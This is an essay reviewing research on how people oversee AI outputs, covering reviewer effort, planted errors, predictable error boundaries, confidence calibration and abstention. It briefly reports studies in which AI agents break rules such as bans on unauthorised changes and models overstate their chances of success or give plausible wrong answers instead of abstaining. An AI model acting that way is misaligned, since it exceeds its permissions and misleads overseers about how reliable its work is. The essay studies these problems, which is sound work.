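Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes their result as showing that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI tool because a more reliable one is harder and more expensive to monitor. A summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative adds that the employer may also delay adopting the better AI, or use it without oversight and accept occasional failures. Yin, Su and Li treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of the *C*/*p* bound.

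The simple case above can produce this preference. Suppose each missed error costs the employer 1,000, which is 2,000 times the cost of a full check. At a 15% error rate, the employer does best by paying 6.67 per correct output, which buys full effort and leaves no errors. At 5%, full effort costs 20. At 1% it would cost 100, so the employer does better to drop the review and accept an average loss of 10 per output. An employer offered these three systems at the same price would therefore choose the one that errs most. A more accurate AI is the better choice only if its error rate is below about 0.67%, and the employer would then use it without review.

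This arithmetic exaggerates the paradox because it assumes that a reviewer who tries hard enough corrects every error, and it leaves out the time that an accurate AI saves. On the same assumptions, an AI that was always wrong would cost the least, at 1 per output, because the reviewer would just do the job. Even so, the cost of overseeing a system can rise as its errors become rarer, and an employer may respond by giving up on oversight.

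The Wharton summary also reports that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others than with a uniformly reliable one. The same model shows why. Suppose the assistant makes 150 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the errors could be anywhere, a manager who puts an effort of 0.5 into every output catches 75 of them, at a cost to the employer of about 3,080. Now suppose everyone knows that all 150 errors are in 300 tax answers and none are in the other 700 outputs, which are letters. The manager can ignore the letters. Half of the tax answers are wrong, so a reward of 1 per correct answer is enough to produce the same effort on them, and the employer pays only 225 to catch 75 errors.

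An assistant with uneven abilities takes less effort to oversee than a uniform one, provided everyone knows where it makes errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and use its answer unchecked. Because doing the task themselves takes effort, they delegate more than is good for the organisation. They over-delegate more when the AI's performance is more uneven, since an uneven system is less reliable in use than its benchmark score suggests. An uneven assistant may therefore be worse than a uniform one if the manager knows only its average performance.

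In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls this knowledge a "third skill", besides reviewing AI output and fixing it. Cachon also recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. In the model, halving the cost of effort halves the reward needed. A program that marks the suspect region on a mammogram makes its alerts easier to inspect, but a contract summary without page references gives the reviewer no such help.

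### When a better system lowers effort

Effort depends on authority as well as pay. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans of whether a person or an AI should have the final say. In the model, people work harder at gathering information when the decision is theirs. An organisation may therefore gain from letting a person decide even where the AI would decide better, and improving the AI can hurt the organisation if people respond by working less hard.

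In their model, an imperfect AI that has the final say tends to produce the best results when it errs often enough to keep people alert. The model also allows for "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations conflict with what the employee wants, which gives the employee a reason to do the work and argue back. Bainbridge's objection to deliberate failures applies here too, because the model depends on people continuing to use such an AI sensibly.

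Aouad and colleagues separate how much an AI helps when it works from how often it works. In their model, making the AI more helpful without making it fail less often can lower a worker's average output, because the worker counts on the better help and puts in less effort, which leaves less to fall back on when the AI fails. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish. This is a plausible worry about general-purpose assistants, since a new version may write a much better contract summary than the last one and still leave out a clause just as often.

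*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that people know how good their AI is. In its model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result for a time *t*, catching an error with probability 1 − exp(−*t*). A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses *t* to maximise the expected number of successes, based on a belief about the AI's accuracy that may be wrong.

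The table shows this calculation for projects that take 9 units of time to set up, where one unit of review catches 63% of errors. The last column is the number of successful projects in 1,000 units of time.

| AI's true accuracy | Accuracy the worker believes in | Review time per project | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2.5 | 80 |
| 57% | 80% | 0.8 | 82 |
| 70% | 90% | 0 | 78 |
| 70% | 70% | 1.2 | 89 |

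The workers in the second and third rows overestimate the AI equally by Qi and Wang's measure. When the AI improves from 57% to 70%, the worker stops reviewing and completes fewer successful projects than with the 57% system or with no AI. The worker in the last row uses the same 70% system, knows how good it is, and does best. Workers who underestimate the AI do too much reviewing. They still gain from a better system, but less than they could.

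Qi and Wang think such mistakes will last, partly because people use general-purpose models for so many kinds of task that they learn little about one from experience with another, and partly because new versions arrive within months. Both reasons apply more to an office assistant than to a mammogram program. If Qi and Wang are right, overestimation is a larger risk with broad systems, while the contracting paradox is a larger risk with narrow, reliable ones, where people skip checks because they correctly judge that errors are rare.

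### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less when they have a better AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

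The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. They first judged four résumés alone and eight with its help, getting feedback on each decision, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The results below come from those 32 résumés, exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

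| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score out of 10, counting confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, far more than chance would explain. They also clicked on slightly more sections of each résumé, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

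It is much less certain that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. They made one percentage point more correct decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). On the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, they did better by about 0.2 points out of 10, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. The advantage of the worse AI came mainly from recruiters with long experience. Among less experienced recruiters, the 85% AI led to slightly more correct decisions.

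*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) compares both groups of recruiters with the AI working alone. The 85% accurate AI would have beaten both groups by about ten points on its own. Recruiters using it overruled it often enough to lower accuracy from 85% to 74%, and recruiters using the 75% accurate AI improved on it by almost nothing. Collins concludes that people should stay out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

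Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the number. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording may have mattered more than the accuracy. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the time result.

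Neither Dell'Acqua nor Collins gives the detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that recruiters rejected, but the published averages also allow a rough estimate. Because each decision was a yes or a no, we can work it out from how often recruiters agreed with the AI, how often they were right and how often the AI was right. Per 100 résumés, the 85%-accurate AI gave 15 wrong recommendations, and its recruiters accepted about 7 of them. The 75%-accurate AI gave 25, and its recruiters accepted only about one. But recruiters using the 75%-accurate AI also rejected about 23 of its correct recommendations, compared with about 18 in the other group, so the two groups made about the same number of mistakes overall.

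If this estimate is right, reviewers missed more of the more accurate AI's errors, both in number and as a share of the errors it made. A detection rate of about 95% with the 75% AI looks too high for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, and it would fall to about 90% if that AI was actually right on 72% of these résumés. The gap between 90% and about 50% would still be large.

The name "falling asleep" fits the results less well. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI, so the better AI didn't measurably reduce effort, although the worse AI increased it. Recruiters with high-quality AI also made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as Collins quotes it, says they made worse ones. The simple pay model doesn't fit well either. It predicts almost no effort with an AI that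 is right over 99% of the time, but recruiters with that AI still spent 19 seconds on each résumé and overruled the AI on 15% of them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people put in less effort when the AI gives a confident prediction. It also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

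### Planted errors

An employer could also pay for each error found instead of each correct output, which the theorems above don't rule out. In the simple case, with a 1% error rate, a reward of 50 per error found produces an effort of 0.5. The employer then pays the reward on only one output in 200, an average of 0.25 per output. But the reviewer may work for a long time before receiving one of these large payments, and the reward has to rise every time the AI improves.

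Yin, Su and Li instead propose that the employer plant errors. With probability ρ, the system deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong output to which the employer knows the right answer, and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for correcting it. They prove that the reviewer then puts at least some minimum effort into every output, and that the best effort for the reviewer satisfies

ρ·μ(*b*)·*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

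where μ(*b*) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, and *q*′ and *c*′ are the extra detection and the extra cost from a little more effort. The AI's error rate *p* doesn't appear. In the simple case, effort is ρ*b*, so planting errors in 5% of outputs with a bonus of 10 produces an effort of 0.5 whether the AI errs 15% of the time or once in a million. The bonuses cost 0.25 per output on average, against the 49.75 that pay for correct output would cost at a 1% error rate. The employer also has to pay for making the planted errors and for the time reviewers spend on them.

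Planted errors may help even if reviewers aren't paid for finding them, because they make errors more common. The ideal reviewer of the previous section, with a *d*′ of 3, misses 51% of errors at a 1% error rate. If planted errors raise the rate to 6%, the same reviewer misses 28% but makes about seven more false objections per 1,000 sound outputs. The 2007 search experiments, which included bursts of common targets, suggest that real people respond in a similar way. The evidence for the payment scheme itself is weaker. On two existing datasets, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70% and 80%, but the reviewers were simulated and behaved exactly as the model assumes.

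The scheme also works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Otherwise they can work hard on the planted errors and approve everything else unchecked. Yin, Su and Li suggest either altering a correct AI output or reusing past AI mistakes that people have since corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not look like natural mistakes. Past mistakes do look natural, but somebody has to have collected them.

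Such a collection is much easier to build for a narrow system. Every mammogram has the same form, and a screening programme can keep the images of confirmed cancers that its software had tagged "normal". It could then add those images to the worklist with their original tags. The right answer is known from the later diagnosis, and a radiologist has no obvious way to tell an old image from a new one. Evans and colleagues did something similar without AI when they added 50 mammograms with cancer to a hospital's normal workload.

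An old mistake about someone else's contract would be a poor test of the office manager's attention, because the manager knows what they asked for and would notice it at once. The employer would have to alter the assistant's live output, for instance by changing a date or deleting the penalty clause from a summary. Software can do that easily, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought of. A manager who earns bonuses for spotting changed dates will learn to check dates and may still approve an invented court case. The employer also doesn't really know the right answer, because nobody has checked the AI's original summary either.

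Breadth also means fewer planted errors in each subject. If the manager asks five tax questions a month and 5% of answers contain a planted error, the manager will see one in a tax answer about every four months. Planted errors may not be needed for tax, since the assistant already gets so many of those questions wrong. They would be most useful in the letters, which are nearly always right.

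## Whether the reviewer can predict where the system fails

A reviewer who can't check everything has to choose what to check. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on where the errors are and on whether the reviewer knows where to look. A system's average accuracy doesn't show either of these.

Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 cases, 100 of each of ten types, and each gets 150 wrong. The uneven assistant makes 75 errors in tax questions and 75 in currency conversions, while the uniform assistant makes 15 in every type. The reviewer has time to check 200 cases. A reviewer who knows the uneven assistant's weak types can check all 200 cases of those types and cover all 150 errors. With the uniform assistant, checking 200 cases covers about 30 errors and leaves the other 120 unchecked. Even if the uniform assistant made only 30 errors in total, about 24 would go unchecked.

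All of this advantage comes from knowing which types are weak. A reviewer who picked two types at random would also cover 30 of the uneven assistant's errors on average, but would have a 62% chance of covering none. A reviewer who wrongly believed that the errors were in letters and summaries, and checked only those, would never cover any. Bastani and Cachon's result on specialisation, described above, likewise holds only if the weaknesses are predictable.

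The reviewer could find the weak types by checking ten cases of each type. These 100 checks would turn up seven or eight errors in each weak type and none elsewhere. Checking the other 180 tax and currency cases would then find the remaining errors, for 280 checks in total. Finding the weak types takes more checks when the system does a wider range of work. If the 1,000 cases belonged to 100 types instead of ten, testing just three cases of each would take 300 checks.

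### Learning an error boundary from experience

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a system's error boundary by using it. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin advised them whether each object on an assembly line was defective. They could accept the advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

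The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so nobody could judge the objects by looking at them. Workers could earn much only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue circles. The worker needed about half the game to work out that colour didn't matter.

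People earned less when the boundary was more complex, for example when Marvin failed on red squares and small circles rather than only on red squares. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The experiment also compared fixed boundaries with random ones. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% as they played. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. In that version, the share stayed close to 50%, although someone who knew the rule could have chosen correctly at least 85% of the time. Scattered errors on objects that didn't fit the rule seem to have stopped workers from learning the pattern,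 even though errors were nearly six times as common on objects that did.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Marvin was wrong in 15% of the safe cases, so accepting its advice on them earned only 1 cent on average, and workers had little to gain from learning the rule. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are.

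An error boundary can also be fixed but look random to the reviewer when it depends on something the reviewer can't see. If a mammogram program fails on images taken with a certain scanner setting, and the radiologist's screen doesn't show that setting, the failures will seem to have no pattern.

An update can also make what a reviewer has learned out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines updates to systems whose users have learned when to trust them. Suppose a new version of the uneven assistant makes 100 errors instead of 150, but 60 of them are in letters, where it used to make none. A reviewer who still checks only tax and currency covers 40 errors and misses 60. With the older, less accurate version, the same reviewer missed none. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version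 also gets right. Here that is 790 out of 850, or 93%, which sounds harmless despite the 60 missed errors. They recommend that developers consider compatibility when training an update, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in return for errors that people can learn to expect.

### Judging one task by another

Marvin's users had one task and got instant feedback. Someone with a general-purpose assistant keeps giving it new kinds of task, and has to guess where it will fail from how it did on earlier ones.

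Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time.

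Users who guess wrongly about what a model can do can get more wrong answers from a better model. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not simpler single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Having seen the second model do multivariable calculus, the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 100 of the 300 wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

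To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models of the time, including GPT-4. They scored each question as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the probability that people gave to a correct answer. The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident in it. For a user who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. For a user who needs 99% confidence, it had the worst.

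The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. However, the scores at the 99% level range only from 0.379 to 0.392. Almost all of each score at that level comes from the questions the model got wrong, so we can roughly work out what people expected on those questions. They gave all eight models a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4's users would have been only slightly more overconfident than users of the other models. The expectations also came from the statistical model and were based on seeing a single earlier answer, so experienced users might do better.

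People expect a system to fail on hard tasks before easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested whether 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 fail this way. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda, each rated by how hard people expected it to be. The models were more accurate on easier tasks, but they still made errors on very easy ones, except for GPT-4 on science questions. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty.

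A reviewer who skips the easy cases would therefore have missed some errors. In the study's second part, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to verify, were the only tasks on which they seldom accepted wrong answers. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning methods, so its error rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The mismatch between the tasks people find hard and the tasks models get wrong may have outlasted the particular mistakes.

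### Consultants on either side of the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how such a mismatch can affect skilled people in their own field. The 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training in how to prompt it. The paper came out in a journal in March 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers use "jagged frontier" to mean that tasks people find similarly difficult can lie on opposite sides of the line between what AI does well and what it does badly.

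About half of the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, a task the researchers had already found to suit GPT-4. Those with AI completed about 12% more of the 18 subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated roughly 32% higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a good deal of human guidance. The results were as follows:

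| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet but missed a crucial point in the interviews. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's digital institute, D3, attributes the failure to over-reliance. Training in how to use the tool effectively seems to have made things worse, although the difference in correctness between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

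The graders who rated coherence didn't know which recommendation was right, and they judged only how clear and well supported the argument was. AI raised these ratings even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong, so a partner who looked for muddled reasoning as a sign of error would have found less of it.

Because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks in ordinary work. A newer model might well solve this task, but its users would still need to know which others it can't solve.

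A more recent experiment suggests that unevenness is not what puts people off using an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers controlled the errors, so the results concern people's reactions, not the abilities of any current model. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

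More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 to 21. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid about as much as those who had seen it fail on hard ones (23 cents versus 25, p = 0.16). The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to reduce use more.

The bids also fell surprisingly little. If participants had assumed that the tool would keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so.

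Anthis and colleagues suggest separating whether a tool's abilities match what people expect ("alignment") from how clearly people can see where those abilities end ("clarity"). A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty, so it was fairly easy to notice where the tool failed. An office manager using an assistant has no such ordering to go by, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the pattern of failures is hard to see.

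### Confidence as a guide to errors

If the manager can't tell where the assistant will fail, perhaps the assistant can warn them. Many systems can attach a confidence rating to their answers. The rating's usefulness depends on its calibration (how closely it matches how often the system is right) and its discrimination (whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones).

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gets eight right. If it gives 80% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the ratings don't help the manager find the two errors. If it gives 99% for the eight right answers and 90% for the two wrong ones, it is overconfident and so badly calibrated. But its discrimination is perfect, and a manager who checks every answer rated below 95% will find both errors. Discrimination matters more for deciding what to check. Researchers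 usually measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both as part of a wider study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

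- consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result
- robustness, or whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request
- predictability, or whether confidence ratings are a good guide to success
- safety, or how often and how badly the agent breaks rules such as a ban on unauthorised changes

Each model worked as an agent on two sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier work had found free of marking errors. Every agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They asked each agent to rate its confidence when it had finished.

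Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. (The overall score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters.) Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. So on GAIA's open-ended tasks, the newer agents were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but not at predicting which tasks they would fail.

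Consistency was also low. The study scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails at it, scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Agents that could do a task often didn't succeed on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This inconsistency resembles the version of the Marvin game that people couldn't learn. If the assistant gets a tax question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, the manager can't work out a rule about tax questions from either day.

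Two sets of test tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about broad systems, and the airline results are based on little data. An agent that succeeded in 90% of its 130 airline runs would have only about 13 failures from which to estimate discrimination. The researchers also used only one way of turning models into agents for each set.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested overestimated their chances of success. Most were better than chance at distinguishing likely successes from likely failures, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Some leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

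People may be better than the models at judging which cases are predictable, at least if they know the subject. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. The models' stated confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones. However, the models were more accurate on experiments that human experts rated as less difficult and more feasible to predict. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that how difficult people think a task is predicts errors fairly well on average, even though models also fail on some easy tasks.

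A reviewer also can't yet rely on another AI to find the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the step where an agent's work went wrong. On long software tasks, where an early mistake can spoil many later steps, the best model picked the exact step 26.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 21.9% of the time. A guess within three steps would still save a reviewer some time, but GPT-5.5 came that close in only 48.7% of cases. Accuracy reached 63.2% on shorter scientific tasks.

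### What abstaining does for a reviewer

A system that can tell when it would probably be wrong can use that ability by declining to answer. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave models factual questions and measured how often they guessed when they couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

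These rates count only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers most questions correctly and never abstains could therefore make fewer errors overall than one that answers few correctly and usually abstains, yet have a higher rate. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible score.

Suppose two assistants each answer 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 4% of the remaining 150, and the other on 59%. The ideal reviewer described earlier, with a *d′* of 3, reads all the answers.

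| | Guesses 4% of the time | Guesses 59% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 6 | 88 |
| Questions left for the reviewer to answer | 144 | 62 |
| Error rate among answers given | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Share of wrong answers missed | 56% | 23% |
| Wrong answers missed | 3 | 20 |

Abstaining makes the assistant's errors much rarer, so the reviewer misses a larger share of them. But the number missed falls from 20 to 3. Like a narrow, reliable system, the assistant that rarely guesses makes too few errors to keep the reviewer alert. It does far less damage than one that guesses more often, but it leaves the reviewer 82 more questions to answer without help.

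Abstentions may also show the reviewer where the system is likely to fail. If an assistant declines a third of questions about Portuguese tax, its other answers on Portuguese tax deserve a closer look. This works only if abstentions become more common as errors do. Zhou and colleagues found that this mostly didn't happen in models from 2020 to 2023. Later models in the study also abstained much less than earlier ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead, and abstention almost disappeared in GPT-4. The researchers point out that training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% suggests that this decline in abstention was a choice, and that models can improve without it.

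A model that is willing to hold back can still take on too much if it overestimates its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues let models choose whether to attempt tasks where failure was penalized. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they attempted too many tasks. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made significantly better choices as a result, but others did not. Abstaining also can't prevent errors that happen without a question the assistant could decline, such as leaving the penalty clause out of a summary.

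### When a broad system becomes mostly reliable

Broad systems are improving, so their errors are becoming rarer. Those errors could become too rare to keep a reviewer alert while still being too scattered to predict, which would give broad systems the problems of both kinds of system.

The argument for this is that developers fix the predictable errors first. They can collect examples of a known weakness and train the model on them, but they may not know about the scattered errors. Suppose an assistant makes 130 errors in tax and currency and 20 elsewhere, and a new version fixes nearly all of the tax and currency errors. The reviewer checks the same 200 tax and currency cases as before and catches every error in them.

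| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in tax and currency | 130 | 5 |
| Errors elsewhere | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 97.5% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 20 |
| Share missed | 13% | 80% |
| Cases checked per error caught | 1.5 | 40 |

The new version makes one-sixth as many errors, but the same number get past the reviewer, because it eliminated only errors that the reviewer was already catching. The reviewer does have 125 fewer answers to correct. But if the reviewer decides that one catch in 40 checks is no longer worth the time and stops checking, 25 errors get through, more than got past the reviewer with the old version.

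The result depends on the number of scattered errors staying the same. If the new version had halved those too, only 15 errors would get through even with no checking. Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures that people can foresee to rarer ones that they can't. That preference makes sense only up to a point, because errors that are rare enough do little damage even if nobody can predict them, unless a single one could be catastrophic.

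The evidence supports part of the worry. Errors become rarer by definition as a system improves. On predictability, Zhou and colleagues found a pattern close to the one in the table, with better models gaining most on the hard tasks where people expect errors and least on the easy ones where they don't. The flat discrimination scores on GAIA also suggest that the remaining errors in open-ended work are no easier to pick out than before. But discrimination improved on the more structured airline tasks, where the newest models also broke the rules much less often, and some current models hardly ever guess.

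So as broad systems improve, reviewers will probably miss a growing share of the errors, at least in open-ended work. It is much less clear whether they will miss more errors in total, and most of the improvements described here would reduce that total. Finding out would require following the same reviewers from one generation of models to the next, which none of these studies did.

### When a narrow system's inputs change

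All of this may make narrow systems look more predictable than they are. A narrow system can still fail for reasons its users would never guess, especially when its inputs differ from those its makers tested. The mammogram program, for example, did much worse on interval cancers than on screen-detected ones.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment with failures of this kind. Participants played a battle game together with an AI that the researchers had rigged to stop fighting in particular situations. One version failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. This rule is hard to anticipate and unrelated to how difficult the situation is. Players who understood it could switch the AI off at the right moments, or lure the enemy out of the corner so that the AI kept working. The paper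 suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable but complex one.

Real systems seldom have a rule that neat, and a very reliable system gives its users little chance to discover one. Two radiologists read each examination in the German screening study, so at most 40 of the 119 could have come across one of the 20 cancers in examinations the system had tagged "normal", and they would have learned of the mistake only after the diagnosis. One example isn't enough to show where a system fails, so users of a narrow, reliable system have to learn this from the maker's tests or from somebody who collects errors across many clinics.

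Broad systems may even cope better with some changes. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most agents did almost as well when the researchers renamed data fields or switched date formats, though agents meet many other changes in practice. Rewording the instructions, which should have made no difference, affected some models much more.

Narrowness helps mainly because it makes a change easier to notice and test. A clinic knows when it buys a new scanner. Before relying on the program again, the clinic can run a few thousand old and new images through it and compare the results with known diagnoses. It can also set the program aside for a month while radiologists read without it. The office manager's inputs change with every request, and there is no stock of past contracts with known correct summaries to test the assistant on. But if nobody at the clinic runs the test, the radiologists will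 go on trusting a "normal" tag that is no longer as reliable as it was.

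## Checking work outside the reviewer's own field

A reviewer who picks the right output to check still has to recognise the error in it. A radiologist reviewing a mammogram program's results has trained for years to spot what the program is built to detect. An office manager who asks a general assistant about tax often does so because they don't know the rules, so they can't easily tell whether the reply is right. Even if the two systems were equally accurate, the manager would probably miss more of the errors. A firm can pay an accountant to check the tax answers, but it hoped to avoid that expense by using the assistant.

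*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this kind of knowledge can matter. The researchers gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked them to check a figure that an AI had supposedly read from each table. Workers caught 82% of the errors planted by the researchers in which a digit was wrong, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell. They caught 31% of the errors that required applying the study's rules about which emissions counted.

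Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, so seeing a rule does not ensure that someone can apply it. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, and the particular tables may account for part of the gap. A small bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

A low detection rate also reduces how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose 15% of the assistant's tax answers are wrong and the firm loses ten hours to each error, an expected loss of 90 minutes per answer. An accountant who catches 82% of errors saves 74 minutes per check on average, while the manager, who catches 31%, saves 28. If a check takes 45 minutes, it is worthwhile for the accountant but not for the manager. The manager therefore has good reason to skip it, even though the errors will then get through.

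### Three costs of checking

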